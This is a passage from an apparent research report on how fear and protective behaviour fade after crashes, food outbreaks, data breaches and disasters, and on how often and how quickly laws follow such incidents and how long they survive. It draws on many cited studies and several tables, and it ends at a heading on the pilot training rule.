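People may return to an old habit because they are no longer afraid, or because the alternative is too expensive or not good enough. Sales and traffic figures can look the same in both cases, but the price and quality of the alternative help show which reason applies.

DC-10 bookings are the best evidence that concern itself can fade. They recovered within about two months, even though many passengers could choose another aircraft and the airlines apparently did not cut DC-10 fares to win people back. Some passengers may have stopped checking which aircraft they were booking, so the recovery does not show that they came to believe the DC-10 was safe. Lirn and Sheu cite a New York survey in which 89% of people could recall an airline crash from the past three years and only 3% could recall an older one.

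Beef also had cheap alternatives, since the same shops sold chicken and pork, but shoppers soon came back to it. If the cost of other food had forced them to return, beef sales should have fallen much less in poorer areas than in richer ones. The drop was only slightly larger in richer areas, by 0.9% to 1.9% for each extra $10,000 of average income in the first month, compared with a total fall of more than 20%. This is a rough test, because Schlenker and Villas-Boas had income data only for each store's area, not for individual shoppers. The surveys in which confidence in beef rose also suggest that most people had never been very frightened.

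Ito and Lee found that between the year to June 2001 and the year to June 2003, the number of passengers fell by 26% on trips of less than 250 miles but by only about 1% on trips of more than 2,500 miles. Someone afraid to fly from Boston to Washington could take a train, but someone going to Los Angeles would have had to drive for days or stay at home. Many long-distance passengers may therefore have been just as afraid and flown anyway. The airlines also earned about 10% less per passenger mile than they would have without the September 11 attacks, so lower fares probably brought some people back.

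An easy substitute can also make a response outlast the fear that caused it. A shopper who switched from bagged spinach to romaine lettuce in September 2006 may have liked it just as much and had no reason to switch back. Baggage screening prolonged the response to September 11 by making flying less convenient, even for passengers who were no longer afraid.

Recovery time is therefore most informative about fear when people have a cheap alternative and prices have not changed, as with the DC-10. When the alternative is expensive, people may return to their usual behaviour while still afraid.

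In the table, the recovery time for SARS is how long traffic took to return to its previous level, while most of the other recovery times use an estimated baseline. A dash means there is no estimate.

| Event | Largest fall | Time to recovery | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSE, 2003 (Kuchler and Tegene) | – | 2 weeks | Household purchase records, adjusted for trend and season |
| BSE, 2003 (Schlenker and Villas-Boas) | 22% to 26% | About 3 months | Sales in 298 stores, compared with other winters |
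| BSE, 2003 (Crowley and Shimazaki) | 43% below a year earlier | Not recovered after 8 months | Monthly supermarket index |
| E. coli in bagged spinach, 2006 | 63% | 10% still missing after 68 weeks | Model of spending on leafy greens |
| DC-10 crash, Chicago, 1979 | – | Less than a year | Airline market shares |
| DC-10 crash, Sioux City, 1989 | More than a third of DC-10 bookings | Within 10% of normal in 2 months | Travel agents' reservations |
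| Crash near Penghu, 2002 | More than 17.5% of tourists, June to December | – | Comparison with the previous year |
| SARS, 2003 | 40% to 80% at major Asian airports | 9 months worldwide | Comparison with traffic before the outbreak |
| September 11, temporary part | About 31% | 5 months | Monthly traffic model |
| September 11, lasting part | 7.4% | Not recovered after 27 months | Monthly traffic model |

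## What records of self-protection show

People who start buying beef or flying on DC-10s again are only returning to an old routine. Precautions such as freezing a credit report, vaccinating a child or insuring a house against floods take effort or money, so people may drop them while still worried. Credit agencies, insurers and health departments record these precautions, so researchers can follow a response for years.

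The number of people who adopt a precaution each month can fall much faster than the number who still have it in place. Suppose 1,000 households install a burglar alarm in the month after a local break-in, 100 do so the next month, and none do after that. A year later, all 1,100 alarms may still be in place. If the households had hired guards by the month instead, their protection would have lasted only as long as they kept paying.

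### Changed passwords

In one study, most people did not change their password after a breach, and those who did were slow. *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) draws on scrambled records of every password that 249 volunteers typed on their home computers in 2017 and 2018. Sixty-three of them had an account with one of nine organisations that announced a breach in that period. Two of the 63 had changed their password within a month of the announcement, eight within three months, and 21 by the time the records ended.

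Even the figure of 21 probably overstates the response. The volunteers changed passwords 3,041 times in two years, about 12 times each, almost always on sites without a breach. Some of the 13 people who took longer than three months may have changed their password only because they had forgotten the old one, and the study has no comparison group to test this. Most of the 63 used Yahoo, whose breach affected every account.

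A new password stays in place without further effort, but it protects only one account. In the study by Bhagavatula and colleagues, the 21 people who changed a password had on average 30 similar passwords on other sites. Fourteen of them changed some of these within a month, about four each. Twelve of the 21 chose a new password that was no stronger than the old one. The volunteers were mostly students, and the researchers did not know which volunteers had received a notice about the breach.

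### Credit freezes and fraud alerts

A credit freeze blocks lenders from seeing a person's credit report, which makes it hard for a thief to open an account in that person's name. It stays in place until that person lifts it. A fraud alert tells lenders to check an applicant's identity. The basic kind now lasts a year, but it expired after 90 days at the time of the breaches described here. Credit monitoring only warns people about changes to their report.

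In October 2012 South Carolina's tax department announced that a hacker had stolen records covering about 81% of the state's residents. Using a 5% random sample of Americans with a credit record, Mikhed and Vogan (2017), in *How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit*, compared South Carolinians with people in North Carolina and Georgia, very few of whom had lost any data. Before the breach, sign-ups for credit protections had followed similar trends in the three states. In the quarter of the announcement, relative to their neighbours' odds, South Carolinians' odds of placing a credit freeze rose 34-fold, their odds of placing a basic fraud alert rose fivefold, and their odds of signing up for credit monitoring rose 48-fold.

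These ratios are large mainly because hardly anybody had used the services before. Cheney, Hunt and colleagues (2014), in *Consumer Use of Fraud Alerts and Credit Freezes*, estimated that 2.2% of South Carolinians with a credit record placed an alert or a freeze after the breach. Most of those who did had good credit scores. By contrast, 29% signed up for monitoring, which the state advertised and paid for.

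New alerts and freezes stayed above normal for about two quarters. Sign-ups for monitoring lasted about a quarter longer, probably because the state extended the deadline for free enrolment. Cheney and colleagues found that the number of active alerts soon fell as their 90 days ran out, but the number of active freezes was still high when the data ended in September 2013.

The 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit agency, produced a longer response. Thieves obtained data on 147 million Americans, more than 70% of adults. In *Does Experience Matter?*, Blascak and Toh (2026) used about 12 million credit records and found that the share of people with an active credit freeze rose from 0.7% before the breach was announced to 2.8% afterwards. The probability of placing a new freeze rose by one percentage point in the quarter of the announcement. It then fell, but was still above its earlier level at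 the end of 2018, more than a year later.

Because the breach reached most adults, Blascak and Toh could not compare victims with similar people whose data were safe. They measured the change from the quarter before the announcement, so later events could also have contributed. For example, a federal law made freezes free across the country in September 2018, though that was too late to explain why new freezes were still high in early 2018. Blascak and Toh suggest that heavy media coverage had taught people that freezes exist, which would make it easier to place one long after people had stopped being afraid.

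The average freeze in their data lasted 5.6 quarters. This figure is too low, because the data end in December 2018 and cover at most six quarters of any freeze placed after the breach. Many of these freezes were still active then, so they are censored cases, like laws still in force.

### Customers who leave or spend less

Few customers leave a company for good because it lost their data. *One-Fourth of American Adults Notified of Data Breach in Past Year* (2016), from the research organisation RAND, reports a survey of 2,038 adults. Only 11% of those who remembered ever getting a breach notice said they had stopped dealing with the company. The survey has no comparison group, and some of the 11% might have left anyway.

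In *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior*, Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018) used a retailer's transaction records to compare customers whose data was stolen with customers whose data was not. The retailer sold through several channels, and the breach affected only some of them. Victims' spending fell significantly relative to that of other customers, and they moved some of their purchases to the unaffected channels. Loyal customers reacted less. According to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, a later review of this research by Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), the fall in spending wore off over time.

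Studies that give a duration mostly put it at three months or less:

- After a breach at an Indian food delivery platform, digital payments fell by 9% relative to cash payments, and the gap had disappeared three months later. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information*, found even weaker effects after breaches at a bank and an online grocer.
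- A breach of more than 380 million customer records in the hotel industry reduced the company's revenue for about two months, according to Molitor, in *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements*.
- After the breach of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, users searched and sent messages less and deleted more photos. Turjeman and Feinberg, in *When the Data Are Out*, saw signs of a return to normal by the third week.

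Hydari and colleagues found no response at Home Depot, an American chain of home improvement shops, which lost the details of 56 million payment cards in 2014. They reasoned that angry customers could easily leave only if a competitor was nearby, so they compared 188 stores that had a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles with 114 stores that did not, over 20 weeks. Sales and visits followed the same course in both groups after the announcement of the breach. They conclude that laws requiring companies to disclose breaches may not work through lost sales the way lawmakers intended.

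The Home Depot sales estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with a fall of up to about 16%. The estimate for visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The method would also miss any drop in customers that was equal across both groups of stores, for example if people put off a new kitchen.

People may keep using a service because leaving is hard. In 2018 Facebook let its users check whether the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained their data. Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues (2026), in *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*, surveyed 380 users before and after this notification. Victims lost more trust than other users and were less willing to stay on the site, though the differences were small. Six months later the differences had disappeared among the 183 people who answered again, but a sample that small could have missed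 a small lasting difference. One of the researchers, Sabherwal (2026), in *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches*, attributes the recovery mainly to inertia and the difficulty of switching, rather than to restored confidence.

Patients behaved differently after a data breach at University of Washington Medicine. Public Citizen's *Study finds consumer medical data breaches can cause consumers to switch providers* quotes research based on location records from a quarter of Seattle's population. The research found that 77% of consumers cut their visits by 18%, and that the effect was still there after ten months. About 9% switched to another provider. Patients who have registered with a new doctor have little reason to go back, like the shoppers who switched from spinach to lettuce.

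### Breach fatigue

With thousands of breaches a year, people might stop reacting to the notices, which researchers call breach fatigue. In the RAND survey, 62% of those who remembered a notice reported accepting free credit monitoring, which RAND took as evidence against fatigue. That figure is probably too high, because people who acted on a notice are more likely to remember it. In South Carolina, records showed that 29% had signed up. A single survey also cannot show whether the share is falling.

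Blascak and Toh offer a better test of whether people tire of breaches. In 2015 hackers stole the records of about 80 million people from the health insurer Anthem. Residents of the states where the Anthem breach hit hardest reacted slightly more to the Equifax breach two years later, whereas fatigue would have made them react less. Their probability of placing a new credit freeze rose by 0.3 percentage points more than that of people elsewhere, although this difference had vanished by the end of 2018. Some of them had probably learned about freezes after the Anthem breach.

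The classification is crude because it counts everyone in a state as a victim if the breach reached more than a quarter of the state's population. States may also differ in other ways. Schlackl and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on how individuals respond to breaches and consider the extent of fatigue unclear. On present evidence, earlier breaches do not seem to have made Americans less willing to take a precaution once they know how to take it.

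### Vaccination and hand washing after outbreaks

An outbreak of whooping cough persuades some parents to vaccinate their children. *Does Disease Cause Vaccination?* (Oster, 2016) combined American county records of disease and vaccination. A large outbreak in a county reduced the share of children starting school unvaccinated the following year by 28%, or 1.2 percentage points from an implied level of about 4.3%. The reduction was larger in states whose health departments directly coordinated the response to outbreaks.

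In *Does disease cause vaccination?* (2018), the published version, Oster reports that parents' vaccination response does not reflect changes in the future risk of disease, and argues that parents are short-sighted and irrational. Her 2016 paper suggests that they perceive more risk once they hear of any case, which is consistent with the availability heuristic.

It is less clear whether outbreaks lead parents to get younger children their first doses on time. *The Effects of Perceived Disease Risk and Access Costs on Infant Immunization* found that outbreaks in a state during pregnancy or the first two months of life made parents more likely to vaccinate on time, mainly in poorer and less educated groups. But a study of 121,000 infants in Washington State, reported by Seattle Children's hospital, found no significant change. The share with up-to-date vaccinations was 67.4% before a whooping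 cough epidemic, 69.5% during it and 67.6% afterwards. One of the researchers suggested that parents may have feared side effects more than the disease.

If the two-point rise in Washington was real, it had disappeared among infants who reached the same age after the epidemic. Infants vaccinated during the epidemic stayed vaccinated, but each new group of parents decides afresh, so an outbreak can permanently raise vaccination among one year's children without affecting the next year's.

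Increased hand washing apparently lasted for years in Mexico after the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, although a precaution that must be repeated every day should be among the first to fade. Agüero and Beleche (2017), in *Health shocks and their long-lasting impact on health behaviors*, compared areas that had many H1N1 cases with areas that had few. Diarrhoea, which hand washing helps to prevent, fell more among young children in the areas with more influenza. An early version of the paper estimated that their hospital discharges for diarrhoea fell by about 9% for every 1,000 influenza cases. The reductions were still present three years after the pandemic ended.

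Agüero and Beleche inferred hand washing from the fall in diarrhoea and from Google searches for information, without observing it directly. They also checked other causes of hospital treatment and the years before 2009, which makes a coincidence less likely. Habit alone may not explain the lasting change. Any schools or clinics that installed soap dispensers in 2009, for example, would have made hand washing easier for years.

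COVID-19 is a poor guide to how long people keep up precautions by choice, because many governments required masks and distancing and the disease kept circulating. American searches for "hand sanitizer" rose only briefly, but they do not measure how long people went on using it.

### Flood insurance

Flood insurance provides the best measurements of a slow decline in self-protection. A standard American flood policy runs for a year, so researchers can observe how many homeowners buy or renew one long after a flood. Homeowners may respond differently to a technological harm, however, because floods are natural hazards and there may be nobody to blame for them.

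Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used national records of large regional floods and flood insurance policies. He compared communities that had a flood with others, assuming that which ones flood in a given year is random. Insurance take-up jumped in the year after a flood. The increase peaked at 9%, then declined steadily, and after nine years was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. If the decline was linear, the response had a half-life of about four years, far longer than any for attention or food purchases.

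Other estimates show a faster decline. Among homeowners who can choose whether to buy flood insurance, a flood disaster raised take-up by about 7% the following year, but the increase was gone after five years. In California, coverage peaked soon after the 1997 floods and then declined, according to the Inkstain blog post *Flood memory half-life*.

A flood does not make another one more likely the next year, so homeowners were not simply responding to a higher risk. Gallagher thinks that some people learn from a flood and later forget it, while others never knew about it. Newcomers may explain part of the decline, since take-up fell faster in places where many people had moved in, according to a summary by the American Economic Association (2016). A community's response can fade even if no one changes their mind, because newcomers did not live through the flood.

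News coverage alone also led people to buy flood insurance. In communities that had no flood but shared a television market with one that did, take-up rose a third as much as in the flooded communities. Mikhed and Vogan found no such effect after the South Carolina breach. Few people in Georgia and North Carolina who received the same television news signed up for protection. They knew that the hacker had taken other people's data, whereas viewers who see a flooded street may wonder whether their own street could flood.

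Part of the increase in flood insurance came from the conditions of federal disaster aid, because homeowners who accept the aid must keep flood insurance. This probably makes the response look larger and longer-lasting than concern about floods alone would have made it.

### One-off actions, habits and yearly purchases

These studies suggest that a precaution lasts longest if it stays in place when the person who took it does nothing. A credit freeze remains until someone lifts it, while the basic fraud alerts in these studies lapsed after 90 days and a flood insurance policy lapses after a year. Someone who avoids a shop has to choose to do so every time she needs something.

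A change at LifeLock, an identity-protection company, tested this prediction directly. LifeLock used to place 90-day fraud alerts automatically for its customers, but it stopped in September 2009 after a lawsuit. The number of active alerts in Cheney and colleagues' sample fell from around 100,000 to about 30,000. The same alerts were still available, and nothing suggests that customers' fears changed that autumn. Most customers apparently did not place new alerts themselves.

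Among people with good credit scores, 24% of those who had an alert in the LifeLock years filed a second one within two quarters, compared with 8% of those who filed their first alert later. LifeLock's customers may have learned to value alerts, or they may have been more careful to begin with.

Cheney and colleagues found that freezes stayed active for six quarters on average and basic alerts for one. Suppose 10,000 people place a freeze and another 10,000 place an alert after the same breach. If people lift a sixth of the remaining freezes each quarter, about 6,900 are left after two quarters and 4,800 after a year. If 8% of the people with an alert at the start of each two-quarter period still have one at the end, 800 have one after two quarters and about 60 after a year.

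| Precaution | If the person does nothing | New take-up | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, South Carolina | Stays | Normal after about two quarters | Six quarters on average, for all US freezes |
| Freeze, Equifax | Stays | Still raised after five quarters | More than 5.6 quarters on average |
| Basic fraud alert, before the 2018 change | Lapsed after 90 days | Normal after about two quarters | One quarter on average |
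| Less spending with a company after a breach | Each purchase is a new choice | – | Usually three months or less |
| Whooping cough vaccine | Doses already given remain | Raised the next year | – |
| Flood insurance | Lapses after a year | Raised the next year | Extra coverage gone after about nine years |
| Hand washing, Mexico | Stops | – | At least three years |

The prediction works well for alerts, for spending after a breach and, with a qualification, for freezes. Unlike a changed password, a freeze gets in the way when its owner wants a loan. Half of the freezes in the example above disappear within about a year. Some owners lift a freeze for one application and then put it back, so the average duration would understate how long they are protected.

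Flood insurance fits this pattern less well. People have to pay for it every year, yet the extra coverage lasted several years, much longer than most fraud alerts. Insurers have a reason to remind customers to renew, and homeowners who received disaster aid are required to. Most people with a fraud alert have nobody to renew it for them, a service LifeLock once provided. How long people keep renewing a precaution may therefore depend as much on who reminds them as on how often it is due.

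Hand washing in Mexico did not fade quickly. It takes seconds, costs almost nothing and fits into a daily routine. Avoiding a familiar shop or a payment app is inconvenient every time, and people stopped doing it within months. How inconvenient a habit is each time may matter more than how often it must be repeated. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one disease in one country, and nobody observed the hand washing.

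## Counts of laws passed after incidents and of laws that survive

A statute, like a credit freeze, stays in place until somebody removes it. But most incidents never lead to a statute, and Congress or a state legislature can take years to pass one. The lasting legal effect of a typical incident therefore depends first on how likely legislators are to act, and only then on how often the laws they pass survive.

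### How often an accident changes the rules

A count of accidents that led to new rules should start with all accidents, including those that changed nothing. *Review and Analysis of the Effects of Major Aviation Accidents* (Lagos, Motevalli and colleagues, 2006) started with an insurance database that lists losses whether or not any rule changed afterwards. Lagos and colleagues took 137 events between 1988 and 2003 that involved scheduled passenger jets, either of American airlines or in American territory, and excluded bombings and hijackings. They asked 14 aviation safety experts which events had led to significant changes in policy, regulation or technology. Six replied, and together they named 26 events. After checking congressional and Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) records, Lagos and colleagues kept 14 of the 137, or about one in ten.

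That rate overstates how often incidents led to statutes, because it also includes new warning devices and agency rules. It probably understates the rate for salient incidents, because the 137 events include some that few people heard about, such as a flight that lost all four engines in volcanic ash, restarted them and landed with nobody hurt. Over the same period, Congress held 139 hearings on aviation safety and passed 18 laws on it.

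The number of deaths in an accident was a poor guide to the policy response. In April 1988 part of the cabin of Aloha Airlines Flight 243 tore away at 24,000 feet. Few people died, but Congress held seven hearings on ageing aircraft and passed a research law that year and the Aging Aircraft Safety Act in 1991. The crash of USAir Flight 427 in 1994 killed 132 people but led to fewer hearings and new rules. Manufacturers and airlines were already worried about jets reaching the end of their design life, so the Aloha accident drew attention to a problem that specialists had begun to work on, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

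### Earthquakes and hurricanes

Birkland found a similar contrast between two natural hazards. In *After Disaster*, he modelled the political attention a disaster gets from its news coverage, damage and geographical scope, the groups that mobilise around it and the tone of the debate. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes. His lecture slides, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland 2005), list the measures that followed each earthquake, most of them Californian. For 12 of them he gives both a year and a single earthquake as the cause. Four came in the same calendar year as the earthquake, five in the next year, and the other three after two, three and four years, so the median delay was one year. Two of the 12 followed the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, which did no damage in California.

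Birkland could find only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much as earthquakes had. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977 but did not create one for windstorms until 2004, when it copied the earthquake model. Birkland attributes the difference partly to the large professional community that pressed for an earthquake programme and to California's capacity to put the lessons of earthquakes into practice. He adds that earthquake protection relies on engineering, while hurricane protection relies on unpopular limits on coastal building.

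Newspaper coverage is consistent with this. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland found that 210 of 345 New York Times stories on earthquakes from 1990 to 2002 did not concern an actual event, compared with only 13 of 376 on hurricanes. Stories about where to build a nuclear plant, for instance, would mention the risk of an earthquake. Public discussion of earthquakes therefore continued between disasters, and specialists had more chances to prepare proposals before the next one.

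The list of earthquake laws includes only laws that passed, so it has the selection problem that Geddes described and the aviation study avoids. We also can't tell from it whether an earthquake caused a law or the legislature would have passed it anyway.

### Gun laws after mass shootings

The best evidence on whether an incident causes legislation comes from American states. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected all 20,409 gun bills that state legislators introduced between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They matched these bills to 169 mass shootings that killed at least four people, excluding shootings connected to gangs or other crime and those in which most of the dead were the killer's relatives.

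For each shooting, the researchers compared the change in the state's gun bills with the change in other states over the same years. This gives a credible baseline as long as the timing of shootings is close to random. They tested whether any of 32 economic, demographic and policy variables predicted a shooting, and only unemployment did. They also assigned imaginary shootings to states at random and found no effect.

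In the year after a mass shooting, legislators introduced 15% more gun bills, or 2.4 extra bills in the average state. Each additional death in the shooting raised the number of bills by 2.3%. Mass shootings accounted for only 0.13% of gun deaths, and Luca and colleagues estimate that about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides have the same effect on bills as one death in a mass shooting. They call that figure imprecise, partly because ordinary homicides are not random in the way mass shootings are.

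The effect on laws was weaker and depended on which party controlled the legislature. Across all states, the number of gun laws rose by 9%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero change.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | +48% | +11% (not significant) |
| Gun laws enacted | +32% | +7% (not significant) |
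| Laws that loosen restrictions | +115% | Fall (not significant) |
| Laws that tighten restrictions | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The clearest legal effect of mass shootings in this period was looser gun laws in Republican states. Luca and colleagues suggest that the attention gives the majority party a chance to do what its supporters already wanted. Supporters of gun rights were also much better organised. Gun-control organisations had less than a tenth of the membership of the National Rifle Association, the main gun-rights group. After the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the state's legislature allowed teachers to carry guns in schools. The only significant rise in stricter laws came after shootings with ten or more deaths, and it is based on 11 cases.

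The eight people hired to read summaries of the laws often disagreed, so the results on direction use only 37% of the laws. Because the study compares states with one another, a shooting that prompted every legislature to act at once would appear to have no effect. The study also covers only the year of a shooting and the year after it, so it does not show how long the extra activity lasts.

Legislators seemed to respond to news coverage as well as to deaths. An hour of gun-related coverage on the evening television news in the ten days after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills. But shootings with more deaths also get more coverage, so the two effects are hard to separate.

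### How long Congress takes

The table lists ten incidents that led to a federal statute and three that did not. The delay runs from the day of the incident, or the day it became public, to the president's signature. In the last three rows, the delay is counted to January 2025, when the 118th Congress ended and its unpassed bills expired.

| Incident | Date | Federal statute | Signed | Delay in months |
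|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatsworth train collision, California | September 2008 | Rail Safety Improvement Act | October 2008 | 1 |
| September 11 attacks | September 2001 | Aviation and Transportation Security Act | November 2001 | 2 |
| Sago mine explosion, West Virginia | January 2006 | MINER Act | June 2006 | 5 |
| Aloha Airlines Flight 243 | April 1988 | Aviation Safety Research Act | November 1988 | 6 |
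| Equifax breach | September 2017 | Free credit freezes, in a banking law | May 2018 | 9 |
| Colonial Pipeline cyberattack | May 2021 | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | March 2022 | 10 |
| Colgan Air Flight 3407 | February 2009 | Airline Safety and FAA Extension Act | August 2010 | 18 |
| Bhopal gas leak, India | December 1984 | Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act | October 1986 | 22 |
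| Pan Am Flight 103 bombing | December 1988 | Aviation Security Improvement Act | November 1990 | 23 |
| E. coli in spinach | September 2006 | Food Safety Modernization Act | January 2011 | 52 |
| East Palestine derailment, Ohio | February 2023 | No rail safety statute | – | More than 23 |
| Cambridge Analytica and Facebook | March 2018 | No general privacy statute | – | More than 81 |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill | April 2010 | No drilling safety statute | – | More than 176 |

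Among the ten incidents that led to a statute, the median delay was about nine and a half months. Including the three censored cases, which had no statute as of January 2025, raises the median to about 18 months. If Congress has passed a statute in any of those cases since then, the median would not change, because all three delays were already longer than it.

Even 18 months is too short an estimate of the delay before a law for a typical incident, because all 13 incidents are well known. If only about one accident in ten leads to any important change, as in the aviation study, more than half of all accidents never produce a law, so there is no median delay to calculate.

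Shifts in opinion fade a good deal over such delays. If they faded as fast as the drop in support for offshore drilling did after the Gulf oil spill, about 30% of a shift would remain after nine and a half months, and about 11% after 18 months.

The shortest delay, the five weeks after the Chatsworth train collision, covers only the last step in passing the law, because both houses of Congress had already passed versions of the rail safety bill before the crash. In other cases the delay depended on the congressional calendar, because supporters attached the new rules to bills that Congress was going to pass anyway. The right-to-know rules after Bhopal were part of a renewal of Superfund, and the airline rules after the Colgan crash were part of an extension of the FAA's authority. Free credit freezes came in a law that otherwise loosened the rules for many banks. A proposal with plenty of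 support can therefore wait for months because no suitable bill is moving through Congress.

The longest delay was the 52 months between the 2006 spinach outbreak and the food safety act. *Foodborne illness outbreak in fall 2006 linked to spinach* (2013), a note from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, reports that the act followed several major outbreaks traced to produce. If a later outbreak was the decisive one, the relevant delay was much shorter. The spinach outbreak may have helped put the proposal on the agenda without being enough to pass it.

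After the Pan Am bombing, relatives of the dead kept pressing politicians to act. Victims of Pan Am Flight 103's *Aviation Security* describes how members of the relatives' group met many senators and representatives on the 103rd day after the bombing and then met President George H. W. Bush. The 1990 act put a presidential commission's recommendations into effect. Congress passed the second act 11 years later, within about two months of the September 11 attacks. Government Executive's *It Takes a Tragedy* (2003) calls those attacks the third pivotal event in the FAA's long effort to detect explosives. The second act required the government to screen all checked luggage by the end of 2002 and moved aviation security from the FAA to the new Transportation Security Administration.

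An act of Congress may also leave the detailed rules to an agency, which adds delay. Lagos and colleagues found that the FAA issued many of its new rules on ageing aircraft only after 1998, ten years after the Aloha accident. By then the explosion of TWA Flight 800, a 25-year-old jet, had renewed attention to the subject. The final rule on ageing aircraft came in January 2005, nearly 17 years after the accident that prompted the first hearings.

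### The spread of breach notification laws

Laws requiring organisations to tell people when their personal data is stolen spread from state to state. In April 2002 a hacker broke into a California payroll database that held the records of about 265,000 state employees. California passed the first of these laws later that year, and it took effect in July 2003.

No other state followed California for more than two years. In February 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that criminals posing as customers had bought personal records from it. It first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, because only California required notice, and notified about 110,000 people elsewhere after public protests. Roughly twenty states passed notification laws that year, and 46 had one by the end of 2010. Kentucky followed in 2014 and New Mexico in 2017. South Dakota and Alabama were last, in March 2018, six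 months after Equifax announced its breach.

The median state passed its breach disclosure law in 2006, four years after California, and the slowest took 16 years. One incident led to California's law and a second led other states to follow, but the public might never have heard about the second without California's law. Because disclosure laws make later breaches public, which creates demand for more laws, it is hard to treat each breach as an independent cause.

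Congress had not passed a general national breach notification law by January 2025, despite many opportunities. Counting only federal statutes would therefore miss most of the legal response to breaches.

Gun bills did not spread in this way. Luca and colleagues found that a shooting had no significant effect on neighbouring states. This may be because legislators of both parties could support notifying victims of a data theft and copy another state's text, whereas the two parties wanted opposite things on guns. But the gun study looked only for a quick response among neighbours, and most states took years to copy California's data-theft law.

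### How long laws and programmes last

Researchers who measure how long laws last first have to decide what counts as a law's end. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied how long important federal laws keep the terms that their original supporters agreed on. Any later change to those terms counts as the end, whether it strengthens or weakens the law. They argue that political conditions when a law is enacted influence how soon it is changed, especially whether different parties control Congress and the presidency and how far apart the House and Senate are in ideology.

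Amending a law does not necessarily weaken it, as American disaster relief shows. The table of legislation in *Lessons of Disaster* lists general relief acts from 1950, 1966, 1969, 1970, 1974, 1988, 1993 and 2000. The median interval between them is five years, so most were short-lived if a law survives only while its original bargain is unchanged. But Birkland shows that Congress mostly added to them, with help for rural communities, grants for temporary housing and more money to reduce future damage. Relief is popular and its costs are spread over all taxpayers. Amendments to a safety rule that a few firms pay for could easily weaken it.

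Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed programmes instead of texts. They examined domestic programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003 and found that terminations and restructurings are common and that budgets change significantly, contrary to the common view that federal programmes never die. A Congress is most likely to end, alter or cut a programme when its partisan make-up differs greatly from that of the Congress that created the programme.

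If so, the risk to a law does not fall smoothly with age. It can stay low for a decade and then jump after one election, which would put steps in the survival curve. A half-life calculated from quiet years would be too long. The finding also suggests that a law is more likely to survive if both parties voted for it, since a change of majority would replace fewer of its supporters.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 to test Downs's 1967 claim that the older a government bureau is, the less likely it is to die. In their model, politicians close an agency only after they have had time to learn how it performs, so the risk of closure should start low, rise and later fall. They found that the risk does change direction in this way, rather than only falling with age as Downs expected. They also reasoned that,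 because closing an agency costs money, politicians should be least likely to do it when the deficit is high.

Early survival figures are misleading when the risk of abolition rises before it falls. If an agency's yearly risk is 1% in the first three years, 6% in the next five and 1% after that, 97% of agencies survive three years. An analyst who assumed a constant risk would then predict that 82% survive 20 years, but the true figure is 63%. Rules written after recent incidents are still in this early period.

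A programme's legal basis also affects whether it survives. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) created Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for disasters. The administration of George W. Bush ended it in 2001. Some members of Congress tried to restore $25 million for the project and failed, although local officials credited it with limiting the damage from an earthquake near Seattle that year. Birkland thinks that FEMA could end it easily partly because it was an initiative of the agency's director and Congress had never required it. The project also had few local defenders. The earthquake programme that Congress created by statute in 1977 was still running when Congress renewed it in 2004. But earthquake specialists had defended that programme for decades, so the two differed in more than their legal form.

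A law gives no protection if Congress doesn't fund it. Congress passed a Federal Flood Insurance Act in 1956, but the programme never started because the House refused to fund it. A second act created the current programme in 1968.

### Laws passed after incidents compared with other laws

None of these survival studies separates laws passed after an incident from other laws, and no large study appears to have compared the two. It is therefore unknown whether laws passed after a vivid incident last longer or shorter than average.

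Laws passed after an incident could last either longer or shorter than other laws. Legislators who act within months may write a rule that works badly, and its supporters may lose interest before the firms that pay for it do. But a shocking event can bring in votes from both parties, which should protect a law if partisan change is the main danger. Legislators may also respond with laws that change little and that nobody bothers to repeal. Luca and colleagues found a small increase in minor laws after shootings, but it was not statistically significant.

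A researcher could use their data to test directly whether gun laws passed after mass shootings last as long as other gun laws. The researcher would mark which of the 3,199 laws a state passed in the year after a mass shooting, then compare what share of each group legislatures later repealed or amended. Comparing laws from the same state would remove many differences between places, and treating laws still in force as censored cases would account for their different ages. The result would apply mainly to gun laws, on which the parties are unusually far apart. To run the same test on safety rules for aircraft, food or software, the researcher would need to determine which laws passed because of an incident. That can be hard to decide, as it is for the rail safety act of 2008.

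## Case histories of rules written after accidents, outbreaks and breaches

Rules erode in five main ways. Officials repeal all or part of them, postpone their deadlines, grant waivers or fail to enforce them, or courts strike them down. Counting the laws that survive misses most of this erosion. Most of the cases below are from the United States, and almost all the rules eroded in at least one of these ways.

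### The 1,500-hour rule for pilots

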